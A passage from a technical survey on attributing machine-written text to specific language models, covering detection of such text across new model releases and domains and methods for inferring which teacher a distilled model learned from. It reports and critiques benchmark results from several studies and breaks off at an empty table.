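Continuing to train the classifier only on texts from the new model, even thousands of them, causes catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a classifier has been trained to recognize texts by GPT and Claude, and its developer trains it further on texts by DeepSeek alone. Each text raises DeepSeek's score and lowers the other two. No text raises those two again, so the classifier will eventually label every text as DeepSeek's.

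Retraining on all the old and new texts together avoids the problem, but the developer may no longer have the old texts or the right to use them. Class-incremental learning means adding new classes with few or none of the old texts. Liu and colleagues were the first to test it on attribution. They trained classifiers on human writing and four models, then added a fifth model while keeping fewer than 100 of the old texts. The scores below are F1 averaged over all six sources in three academic fields.

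| Method of updating | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Further training only | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| LwF | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| iCaRL | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| BiC | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Training on everything at once | 0.82 | 0.84 |

LwF penalises the classifier for departing from its old predictions, and it made no difference here. iCaRL keeps a small set of old texts and trains on them alongside the new ones, while BiC corrects the final layer's bias towards the new class. iCaRL and BiC each recovered about a quarter of the lost performance, but both remained well short of ordinary training.

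### Updating without the old texts

In *When New Generators Arrive*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) propose RidgeFT, a method that stores no old texts. It fine-tunes an encoder on the initial sources and then freezes it, so the embeddings of old texts do not change. Only the final layer changes when a new model is added.

Each embedding first goes through two fixed steps. The first shrinks the directions in which texts from the same source vary most, since those mostly reflect subject and length. The second multiplies the result by a fixed random matrix and sets negative numbers to zero, which gives 4,096 features, z. These features let the final layer draw more complex boundaries.

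The final layer is a ridge regression. It looks for weights that give each text a score near 1 for its true source and near 0 for the others, with a small penalty on large weights. Unlike a layer trained with cross-entropy, it has an exact solution:

W = (A + λI)⁻¹B

A is the sum of zzᵀ over all texts, and each column of B is the sum of z over one source's texts. λ sets the penalty, and I is the identity matrix. The solution depends on the texts only through these sums, so RidgeFT can store the sums for each source and the number of texts, then delete the texts. When a new model arrives, RidgeFT computes that model's sums, adds them to the others and solves the equation again. If the encoder is frozen, the result is the same as if RidgeFT had kept all the texts.

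A small example with two features and no penalty shows how this works. Suppose GPT's texts all have features (1, 0) and Claude's all have (0, 1), with one text from each. A is then the identity matrix, and the weights are (1, 0) for GPT and (0, 1) for Claude. DeepSeek arrives with one text at (1, 1), which the old weights score 1 for both GPT and Claude. Adding DeepSeek's sums changes the weights:

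| Source | Old weights | New weights | Score for (1, 0) | Score for (0, 1) | Score for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | (1, 0) | (2/3, −1/3) | **2/3** | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Claude | (0, 1) | (−1/3, 2/3) | −1/3 | **2/3** | 1/3 |
| DeepSeek | none | (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | **2/3** |

The new weights, shown with the scores they produce, classify all three texts correctly. Adding DeepSeek also changed the weights for GPT and Claude, although the method did not reuse their texts.

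RidgeFT also divides each source's sums by roughly its number of texts, so that older models with many examples don't outweigh a new model with few. In a test with a fifth of the usual data for the new model, this raised F1 on that model from 0.76 to 0.88.

### How well RidgeFT keeps up

In the main test, the classifier started with five sources and added a sixth. RidgeFT then had an F1 of 0.902 on the old sources, 0.804 on the new one and 0.886 overall. The best rival method scored 0.037 lower overall, and RidgeFT led by 0.107 on the new source. Before the update, the classifiers had scored about 0.93 on the original five sources, so F1 on those sources fell by about 0.03. Part of that drop was unavoidable because adding a sixth label creates another way to misclassify their text.

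The rival methods included iCaRL and BiC, which averaged about 0.84 to 0.85 here. Liu and colleagues had reported only 0.64 to 0.66 for them, mostly on the same academic texts. The difference must come from the training, possibly from Liu and colleagues' very low learning rate, so forgetting is probably a less severe problem than their results suggested.

Scores fall as more models arrive. In one test, the encoder trained on six sources and then stayed frozen while 12 more arrived:

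| Number of sources | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RidgeFT, F1 over all sources | 0.965 | 0.913 | 0.840 | 0.779 |
| Nearest average embedding | 0.943 | 0.585 | 0.372 | 0.290 |

Some decline is normal with three times as many labels. The method in the bottom row uses the same frozen encoder but assigns each text to the source with the nearest average embedding. RidgeFT scores higher, so its final layer makes better use of the same information, though it can't restore anything the encoder discards. In another test, the encoder was trained on human writing and text from 2023 models, and four newer models were then added in order of release. F1 on the newest addition fell from 0.94 for Mixtral to 0.70 for Llama 3.1. F1 on the original four sources fell more slowly, from 0.96 before the first addition to 0.89 after the last. A larger encoder raised the score on Llama 3.1 to 0.73.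 Sun, Liao and colleagues suggest retraining the encoder from time to time.

Paraphrasing also lowers RidgeFT's accuracy, which fell from 90% to 26% on machine-written texts after the researchers rewrote them with a paraphrasing program. Training the encoder on paraphrases as well before freezing it raised accuracy to 60%, but a developer who hadn't done this at the start couldn't fix the problem by updating the final layer.

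The remaining confusions are again mostly between related models. RidgeFT mislabelled 10% to 15% of social media posts by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini as the other model's, and 7% to 10% of those by Llama 2 or Llama 3.1.

A RidgeFT update takes a few seconds, whereas retraining on all of the roughly 94,000 texts took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor. That is short enough for a developer who still has the old texts to retrain whenever an important model comes out, so RidgeFT is most useful to developers who can't keep those texts. It still needs a way to reject texts from unknown models, because until someone supplies labelled texts from a new model, RidgeFT will attribute that model's writing to one of the old ones. The tests after each update didn't measure this problem, since they contained only texts from sources that the classifier had already learned.

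## Telling machine text from human text across generators

A teacher or a website moderator may only need to know whether a machine wrote a text, not which machine. Encoder classifiers cope with new releases far better on this coarser question than on attribution. MAABench includes the human-written texts behind its prompts, so Ko and colleagues could train the same designs to tell human from machine text and repeat every test. They also ran four detectors without training them on the benchmark:

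- Fast-DetectGPT measures whether a text's words are more probable, according to a language model, than the words that model would typically pick.
- Binoculars compares how surprising a text is to one language model with how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first.
- IRM measures how much more probable a text is under the chat version of a model than under its base version.
- ReMoDetect uses a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a text. Developers train chatbots to score well on such predictions.

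The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Method | In-distribution | New domains | New releases | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| OTBDetector | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| DA-MTL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Single linear layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ATLAS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (untrained) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
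| Binoculars (untrained) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| IRM (untrained) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| ReMoDetect (untrained) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

When both the domain and the model release are new, the four encoder classifiers still score 0.97 or more at telling machine text from human text, but their attribution accuracy falls to 63–65%. Counting errors on the same texts gives a fairer comparison. With a cutoff that flags 1% of human texts, the single linear layer missed about nine of the 29,700 machine texts from later releases. The same design, used as an attribution classifier, assigned about 8,300 of those 29,700 texts to the wrong model family. When the domain was also new, the detector missed 4% of the machine texts, and the attribution classifier named the wrong family for 35%.

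A detector with an AUROC of 0.97 can still wrongly flag many human texts. On the joint test, OTBDetector would have to flag 10% of human texts to catch 95% of machine texts. DA-MTL could catch the same share of machine texts without flagging any human texts.

### Why the boundary around machine text holds

When a classifier is used only to detect machine text, confusing one model with another doesn't count as an error. Suppose a classifier with the labels "GPT", "Claude", "Gemini" and "human" receives 100 texts by a new Gemini release, and labels 65 of them "Gemini", 33 "Claude" and 2 "human". Its attribution accuracy on these texts is 65%, but it has detected 98% of them, because "Claude" is also a machine label. Merging the model labels into one can't lower any classifier's accuracy on machine text.

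A model's texts can also change more before a classifier mistakes them for human writing than before it mistakes them for another model's. In a simple embedding of two numbers, for example, human texts might be at (−3, 0), GPT's at (3, 1) and Claude's at (3, −1). The sign of the first number separates people from machines, and the sign of the second separates GPT from Claude. If a new GPT release writes texts at (2, −0.5), the classifier will attribute them to Claude but still easily recognize them as machine-written. GPT's texts had to move only 1 unit along the second axis to reach Claude's region, but would have had to move 3 along the first to reach the human one.

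Habits that many models share can create this kind of gap. Nearly all the models in Geng and colleagues' study favoured the word "furthermore", so it is little help in identifying which model wrote a text. But it helps to tell a chatbot from a person, and it remains useful if a new release keeps the habit.

In MAABench, all five trained methods lost slightly more detection AUROC on new domains than on new releases, the opposite of the pattern for attribution. This may be because the new-release test reuses nearly all the human texts from the in-distribution test, while the new domains bring new human texts as well as new machine texts.

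The untrained detectors' scores fell by 0.04 to 0.09 on new releases, although the human texts had barely changed, so the later models must write more like people by the measures these detectors use. The trained encoders evidently rely on other differences, but those could also disappear in future releases. MAABench doesn't test detection on models from developers missing from the training data.

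### Detectors trained only on ChatGPT's answers

In *From Text to Source*, Antoun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a detector trained on one model's text can recognise another's. In a newer test of this kind, Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders on HC3, a collection of questions with one answer by a person and one by ChatGPT. They first tested the encoders on ELI5, which pairs human answers from a Reddit forum with Mistral 7B's answers to the same questions. In both datasets, they matched the lengths of human and machine answers to within 20% so that the encoders couldn't rely on length to tell them apart.

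| Encoder | AUROC on HC3 | AUROC on ELI5 | Accuracy on ELI5 | Average score of human answers, HC3 | Average score of human answers, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 84.0% | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.960 | 84.9% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 88.4% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 79.7% | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 57.3% | 0.22 | 0.85 |

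The last two columns show the probability that the encoder gave to "machine", so human answers should score near 0.

RoBERTa had the highest AUROC on ELI5 but the second-lowest accuracy. It still scored most machine answers above most human ones, but its scores for human answers had risen, and many now passed the cutoff of 0.5. Since RoBERTa caught nearly all the machine answers, most of its errors must have been on human answers, about 40% of which it labelled as machine-written. DeBERTa mislabelled about 85% of them. A new cutoff would correct many of RoBERTa's errors, but choosing one requires labelled texts from the new source. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) advises treating detector results as a reference and not as decisive, partly because benchmarks don't cover the varied conditions of real use.

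Baidya and colleagues blame the change of domain, but about 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. Another possible cause is spacing. In the last two columns of the table, human answers scored much higher on ELI5 only with RoBERTa and DeBERTa, whose tokenisers record whether a space comes before a punctuation mark. The other three encoders' tokenisers discard this. If HC3's human answers had unusual spacing, RoBERTa and DeBERTa could have learned it as a sign of human writing, and would then mistake normally spaced human answers for machine text. Rerunning both encoders with uniform spacing would test this, which Baidya and colleagues didn't do.

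### Five unseen models

Baidya and colleagues also tested the same ChatGPT-trained encoders on answers by five models absent from training: TinyLlama 1.1B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 7B. On HC3's questions, RoBERTa's AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993 for all five. A detector trained on one model's answers can therefore work on answers from several other models, at least for the same kind of question.

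Answers to ELI5's questions were harder to classify. ELECTRA did best, with scores from 0.910 to 0.968. RoBERTa scored 0.858 on Qwen2.5 1.5B, and would have had to flag 41% of human answers to catch 95% of that model's. Scores also depended on the generator, with DistilBERT scoring 0.985 on Llama 2 but 0.845 on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Each dataset had only 200 answers from each model, so the lower scores have a margin of error of about 0.04, but these gaps are much larger.

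DeBERTa scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on ELI5's questions, whichever model wrote the answers. These results are better evidence that DeBERTa is an unstable detector than of how a new domain affects detectors in general, though Baidya and colleagues treat them as evidence that domain shift is the main obstacle. DeBERTa had scored 0.876 on the full ELI5 test, but in another of their experiments it scored 0.53 on 200 unaltered machine answers from that dataset. Neither the domain nor a new generator can explain that difference. The detector's outputs averaged 0.9999 for machine answers and 0.85 for human answers, so many must have been close to 1, where tiny numerical differences decide the ranking.

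Baidya and colleagues ran a similar test on their classifiers for frozen embeddings. They trained each classifier to tell human answers from one model's answers, then tested it on answers from all five models. The table shows some of the AUROC scores on HC3's questions.

| Classifier | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | TinyLlama | TinyLlama | 0.976 |
| Support vector machine | TinyLlama | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.844 |
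| Support vector machine | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.941 |
| Support vector machine | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B | 0.992 |
| Support vector machine | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.818 |
| Random forest | TinyLlama | TinyLlama | 1.000 |
| Random forest | TinyLlama | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.812 |
| Random forest | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.755 |
| Logistic regression | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 |
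| Logistic regression | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 |

The support vector machine transferred best, scoring between 0.818 and 0.941 on models it was not trained on. The highest of these scores was for transfer between two sizes of one Qwen release, and the lowest was for transfer between two generations of Llama. A new generation can therefore also hurt binary detection when the training data come from a single model and the encoder stays frozen. The MAABench detectors, by contrast, had fine-tuned encoders and training texts from five families.

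Baidya and colleagues tested whether detectors do worse on models whose texts are less like those the detectors were trained on. They correlated three measures of the distance between each model's embeddings and ChatGPT's with the encoders' loss of AUROC, separately for two datasets. All six correlations were negative, meaning that detectors tended to lose more on models closer to ChatGPT, but only one was statistically significant (p = 0.027). Two of the measures always rank the models in the same order, so the six correlations amount to four tests. If those tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result by luck is about 19%. The correlations also rest on only five models, so they don't establish that detectors generally do better or worse on models less like ChatGPT.

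### Two very different results for RoBERTa

A second paper from 2026, *WAVEDETECT* by Liu, Qin and colleagues, seems to contradict the good results for RoBERTa. When they tested detectors on medical and legal texts, RoBERTa's average AUROC was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the vocabulary of its training domain.

Baidya and colleagues tested a RoBERTa detector they had fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers, while the WaveDetect paper tested one that OpenAI released in 2019 to detect GPT-2 text, and describes no further training. The machine text in the WaveDetect paper's medical and legal test came from GPT-4o, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models, all years newer than the detector, so the test can't separate the effect of the new subjects from that of the new models.

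The old detector was already weak on more familiar subjects. The first column below gives its average AUROC on RAID, a 2024 benchmark with 11 models, several genres and 11 ways of disguising machine text.

| Detector | RAID | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| RADAR | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| WaveDetect | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

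A detector that scores well below 0.5 can separate human text from machine text, but it tends to rank the human text as more likely to be machine-written. On one of the two legal datasets, OpenAI's RoBERTa scored 0.21, so reversing its ranking would give 0.79. It may have learned from GPT-2's output to associate clumsy or incoherent text with machines, which would lead it to rate a polished GPT-4o answer as more human than a person's hurried one. RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing model to make it harder to fool, has the same problem on medical texts.

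*Benchmarking AI Text Detection* (2025) also found OpenAI's detector and RADAR unreliable on varied subjects and newer models. These results are a good reason not to trust an old detector, but they don't show that a RoBERTa trained on text from current models would fail. The kind of model that produced the training text matters as well as its age. According to *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (2024), the commercial detector GPTZero did much worse on models without chat training, possibly because it had overfitted to chatbots.

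WaveDetect had a large advantage in these tests, because its developers trained it on about six million samples from RAID. It passes a text through Qwen2.5-0.5B and records the probability of each actual token, p(t). It then measures how strongly these probabilities rise and fall at each position τ and scale s:

W(s, τ) = (1/√s) ∫ p(t) ψ*((t − τ)/s) dt

Here ψ is a short wave, ψ* is its complex conjugate, and s stretches the wave. A small s picks up changes from one word to the next, and a large s picks up slower changes over longer stretches. The values of |W| form an image with position on one axis and scale on the other, and an image classifier uses this image to label the text. Like TRACE, the method uses the order of predictable and surprising words as well as their average predictability. Training also adjusts the language model that supplies the probabilities, so WaveDetect's success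 can't be due to the wave analysis alone.

### Detection across model versions

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for detectors that covers successive versions of the same models, as well as fine-tuned and pruned ones (pruning removes part of a model to make it smaller). Liu and colleagues used four of its model families, with news articles, stories and medical texts. The table gives the mean AUROC over each family's releases, followed by the largest change between releases. The WaveDetect results are for the version trained without disguised texts, which did best here.

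| Detector | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveDetect | 0.85 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.07) | 0.78 (0.09) |
| Binoculars | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.83 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.80 (0.08) |
| RADAR | 0.79 (0.03) | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.78 (0.07) | 0.73 (0.03) |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 0.62 (0.15) | 0.69 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.03) | 0.31 (0.55) |

The first three detectors' scores changed by less than 0.1 from one release to another, but they were never good on these families. WaveDetect's training data included text from one release of GPT-4 but none from the other three families.

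MAABench's trained detectors scored nearly 1.00 on new releases, but their training data included older releases of the same families and human texts from the same sources. The comparison suggests that training on some release of each important family helps, even if the release is old, but it can't prove this because the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, genres and detectors.

The large swing in scores for OpenAI's RoBERTa on Gemini is hard to explain, since the three Gemini releases were all variants of 1.5 Flash and no other detector's score changed by more than 0.11 across them. Adding disguised texts to WaveDetect's training lowered its scores on all four families by 0.04 to 0.06, but raised its average on medical and legal texts from 0.83 to 0.96. A developer may therefore have to choose between robustness to new releases and robustness to new subjects.

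### Training a detector to ignore the generator

If a detector relies on patterns specific to the models in its training data, removing information about the generator should help it detect text from new models. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, using text from 20 models in seven families from MAGE, a 2024 benchmark. Their detector passes each text through BERT and splits the embedding into two sets of features, one for detecting machine text and one for identifying the generator, with three steps to keep the sets separate.

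The first is an information bottleneck. It looks for features z that minimise

−I(z; y) + β I(x; z)

where x is the text, y is the label to predict, and I measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards features that predict the label. The second penalises them for carrying anything else about the text, and β sets the size of the penalty. If "human or machine" is the label, a feature that only helps to separate GPT from Llama brings a penalty and no reward.

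The second step mixes the statistics of one set of features into the other during training, so that the detector learns to classify text correctly despite interference from a generator's style. In the third, a separate classifier predicts the generator from the detection features. Pu and colleagues reverse the sign of the update that would help this classifier, so that training changes the features to make it fail.

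They then held out one family at a time and trained on the other six. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Family held out | BERT | Separated features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 60.9% | 68.9% | 8.0 |
| GPT | 78.6% | 82.7% | 4.1 |
| LLaMA | 83.1% | 88.0% | 4.9 |
| OPT | 82.1% | 89.1% | 7.0 |
| GLM | 92.4% | 94.1% | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | 96.4% | 96.7% | 0.3 |
| EleutherAI's models | 96.7% | 97.2% | 0.5 |

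The detector beats BERT by 3.8 points on average. The paper's headline figure of 24.2 points is its gain over Fast-DetectGPT on GLM, where BERT already beat Fast-DetectGPT by 22.5 points. Most of the gain over BERT comes from the families that were hardest to detect, and the bottleneck contributed more than either of the other steps in the two cases that Pu and colleagues broke down by step. Still, the detector misclassified nearly a third of texts when FLAN-T5 was the unseen family. Binary detection can fail badly on an unfamiliar model, although the models tested are all much older than MAABench's.

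More varied training data helped even plain BERT. In another test, Pu and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 12,000 but drew them from two to five families.

| Families in training | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tested on OPT | 72.8% | 73.1% | 76.7% | 78.1% |
| Separated features, tested on OPT | 73.1% | 73.9% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| BERT, tested on FLAN-T5 | 51.2% | 52.9% | 55.0% | 58.1% |
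| Separated features, tested on FLAN-T5 | 54.7% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 64.5% |

Separating the features gained only 0.3 points on OPT with two families in training, but 5.1 points with five, probably because a detector can't learn which habits all models share from only two families. Pu and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than the amount of data, but they didn't vary the amount in this test. Some of the improvement may also come from adding a family that resembles the one held out.

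### Combining experts on different domains

*DEER* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses new domains instead of new generators. It found that a detector trained on two domains together misses some texts that a detector trained on only one of them catches. DEER therefore puts several small networks, called experts, on top of a shared RoBERTa encoder. It trains some experts on a single domain and others on all domains.

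For a text from a new domain, DEER uses a router, a small network, to choose which domains' experts to use. Ma and colleagues trained the router with reinforcement learning because they found that choosing the domain the text most resembles often picks a detector that misclassifies it. To calculate the reward for each choice, they take the probability that the chosen experts give to the right label minus the probability they give to the wrong one, then subtract the average of this difference over all the choices. For example, if three sets of experts give the right label probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the differences are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, with an average of 0.2. The reward is therefore 0.6 for choosing the first set and −0.6 for choosing the third. After training, DEER blends the predictions of the highest-ranked sets, giving more weight to those the router ranks higher.

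Ma and colleagues trained DEER on five of MAGE's domains, including news articles and Yelp reviews, and tested it on five others. The table gives the average F1 on the new domains, calculated from their component tests.

| Detector | Average F1 on new domains |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa without experts | 79.9% |
| Shared experts only | 83.5% |
| Single-domain experts only | 83.8% |
| Both kinds, domain chosen at random | 84.2% |
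| DEER | 85.7% |

DEER scored 5.8 points higher than plain RoBERTa and 2.9 higher than the best rival method. Most of the improvement came from the experts, since choosing a domain at random gave 84.2% and the trained router added only 1.5 points. To add a domain, Ma and colleagues trained 13 million parameters instead of RoBERTa's 125 million, and the detector kept its performance on the old domains.

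F1 on stories rose from 83.7% to 94.4%, but on the two domains with the shortest texts it rose by less than 3 points and stayed below 77%, perhaps because such short texts contain too little evidence to classify them reliably.

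## Attribution applied to models in use

An investigator can also run an attribution method on the output of a released chatbot. The investigator already knows which model wrote the text and wants to find out which other model's writing it resembles. A strong resemblance could indicate that the chatbot was distilled from the other model, because a student model may pick up its teacher's habits. Few developers publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check such a result, so it is best to start with student models whose developers name the teacher.

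### Students with a known teacher

Ko and colleagues retrained ATLAS, their likelihood-based method, only on texts from GPT, Claude and Gemini. They then gave 1,997 of MAABench's prompts to six public student models, two for each family. The students' documentation names their teachers.

For this test, Ko and colleagues measured how much better each family's version of ATLAS predicted a text than the unadapted Qwen2.5-7B did. They compared that gain with the same version's usual gain on texts by Mistral and Llama. For example, GPT's version might gain 0.30 on a text when it usually gains 0.10, while Claude's gains 0.35 when it usually gains 0.30. If both gains vary equally from text to text, the text counts as GPT's because GPT's version exceeds its usual gain by more. A text is rejected if none of the three versions predicts it better than the unadapted model. The shares below include rejected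 texts.

| Student's base model | Teacher | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | 93.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 | 87.3% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8% | 92.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus | 23.0% | 76.4% | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4% | 10.6% | 76.0% | 0.6% |
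| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 1.5% |

The largest share went to the right family all six times, which would happen by chance once in 729 tries. The base model doesn't explain the result, since two students built on Qwen3-8B were matched to different teachers. But the test favoured ATLAS, because at least four of the students were trained on the same releases as ATLAS and every true teacher was on the list.

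### Chatbots with no known teacher

Ko and colleagues then applied the same method to chatbots whose developers report no such teacher. The last two rows show comparison models, which also have no reported distillation from the three families.

| Model | Largest share | Second largest | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT, 41.5% | Gemini, 30.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT, 90.6% | Claude, 9.3% | 0.1% |
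| GLM-5.1 | Claude, 63.6% | GPT, 31.5% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude, 84.7% | GPT, 15.2% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo | Claude, 93.8% | GPT, 6.2% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | GPT, 56.4% | Claude, 43.6% | 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Claude, 85.2% | GPT, 14.8% | 0.1% |
| Grok-4.7 | GPT, 92.2% | Claude, 7.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | GPT, 40.6% | Gemini, 36.2% | 68.2% |
| Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct | Gemini, 43.7% | GPT, 37.7% | 74.6% |

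Four other open-weight models also resembled GPT most, in 59% to 73% of their texts. Some shares in the table are as high as those of the known students.

ATLAS doesn't find a clear resemblance in every chatbot. It rejected at most 1.5% of any deployed model's texts, but about 70% of those by the comparison models, Falcon3 and Granite 3.0. So the deployed models share habits with at least one of the three families. However, the comparison models are small and date from 2024. If recent chatbots tend to write alike for any reason, they would all have low rejection rates, even if their developers hadn't used distillation. A high rejection rate doesn't rule out distillation either, since ATLAS rejected 30% of the texts by a model distilled from GPT-5.

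The resemblance can also change quickly. MiniMax's M2.7 looked overwhelmingly like Claude, while M3 was closer to GPT. MiniMax may have changed its training data, or the measure may be sensitive to ordinary differences between releases. ATLAS may also be biased towards Claude, since its five-family version assigned about a third of the texts from later Gemini releases to Claude.

A different method gives some support for Kimi's resemblance to Claude. When Desai and colleagues asked chatbots to name the source of a text without a list of candidates, the chatbots usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude. They also tended to mistake Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. This makes it less likely that Kimi's resemblance is a quirk of ATLAS or its three-name list, though chatbots may default to a familiar lab when they can't identify the source.

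Recognisable styles could also be a problem for public leaderboards that rank chatbots by blind votes, since a voter who recognises a model is no longer voting blind.

### Why resemblance doesn't prove distillation

With three candidates, ATLAS can only find which of the three is closest. Sun and colleagues showed how much the choice of candidates matters by training a classifier on five of six models and testing it on texts from the sixth. The six were their five chat models and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic data. When Grok was left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of its texts to ChatGPT, but when DeepSeek was left out, 76.0% of its texts were attributed to Phi-4. Without Phi-4 among the candidates, the classifier would have attributed those texts to some other model.

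The same experiment shows that a resemblance between two models' texts isn't enough to tell which model was trained on the other's output. When ChatGPT was left out, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's texts to Phi-4. The ChatGPT model in the test, GPT-4o, came out months before Phi-4, so it can't have been trained on Phi-4's output.

Two models may also resemble each other because both learned from the same material, as with the copies of Llama and Gemma that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on the same ChatGPT conversations. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier was only 55.6% accurate at telling apart three sizes of a model trained from scratch on the same web text, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The same kind of classifier did better on models from different families. Web text now includes much chatbot writing, so a model can pick up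 ChatGPT's habits just from being trained on webpages.

A model can also learn from another through several intermediaries. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) uses an AI agent to trace the published origins of four model releases. It identifies 1,060 models and datasets that the releases depended on, in chains of up to eight steps, including some links the developers had not known about. The count includes only documented links, so the real number is probably higher. For example, part of the training data for a model called DR Tulu goes back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through another project, ScholarQA. A developer's model may therefore write like Claude even if the developer never prompted Claude.

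Finally, developers train chatbots towards similar goals, such as clear and well-organised answers. This alone could bring their styles closer together.

### Tests designed to find a teacher

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 (the students) on the outputs of five larger models (the teachers), then tried to identify each student's teacher from its writing. Measures of text similarity were barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of about 0.52. Part-of-speech patterns identified the teacher with 51% to 71% accuracy, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

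Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, looked instead at how a model changed during training. They score each candidate teacher by

log p(student) − log p(earlier version)

where both terms are average log-likelihoods per token of the teacher's answers. Suppose a student gives teacher A's answers an average of −0.5 and teacher B's −0.7. A looks like the better match. But if the student's earlier version gave them −0.5 and −1.1, training has made only B's answers more likely, so B is the better suspect.

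This method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained, and from ten candidates for seven public students of DeepSeek-R1. Without the earlier version, the same likelihoods never identified the teacher when it was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. The method also depended on the teacher's reasoning traces (the working that some models write out before answering). With only R1's final answers, it failed for all the public students.

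Deciding whether a student's teacher was on the list was harder than picking the teacher from it. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold using students of some teachers, then tested it on students of another teacher after removing that teacher from the list. The test wrongly named one of the remaining models as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on models with unknown histories, and they call the results preliminary. DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which came out two months later. For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model ranked near the top. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, the closest matches were R1 and the earlier QwQ, but the only OpenAI model available for that comparison was the very old GPT-2 XL. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

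An outside investigator often has neither an earlier version of a model nor its token probabilities. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes SCOUT, a method that requires only answers to shared prompts. It compares the student model's part-of-speech patterns with those of each candidate teacher, and corrects for candidates that resemble models in general. If the top two candidates' scores are too close, SCOUT can return no attribution.

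Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 models that various groups had developed further from two students of DeepSeek-R1. On each of four prompt sets, SCOUT matched all 12 to R1 but neither of the two original base models. Wadhwa and colleagues' method matched nine of the 12 to R1 on maths prompts but only one on conversation prompts. This is good evidence that a teacher's traits can survive later training, but the 12 models share one teacher and descend from just two students, so they are far from 12 independent tests. Jang and colleagues also warn that a model SCOUT matches to no teacher may still have had one on the list.

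### The Copyleaks study

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), who all work at Copyleaks, trained three classifiers on texts from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models and accepted a label only when all three classifiers agreed.

The classifiers did not agree on 1.06% of 200,000 new texts from the four families. When they agreed, they were right 99.88% of the time. Bitton and colleagues then used 13,000 prompts to test four models that were not included in the training data.

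| Model | No agreement | Main label |
|---|---|---|
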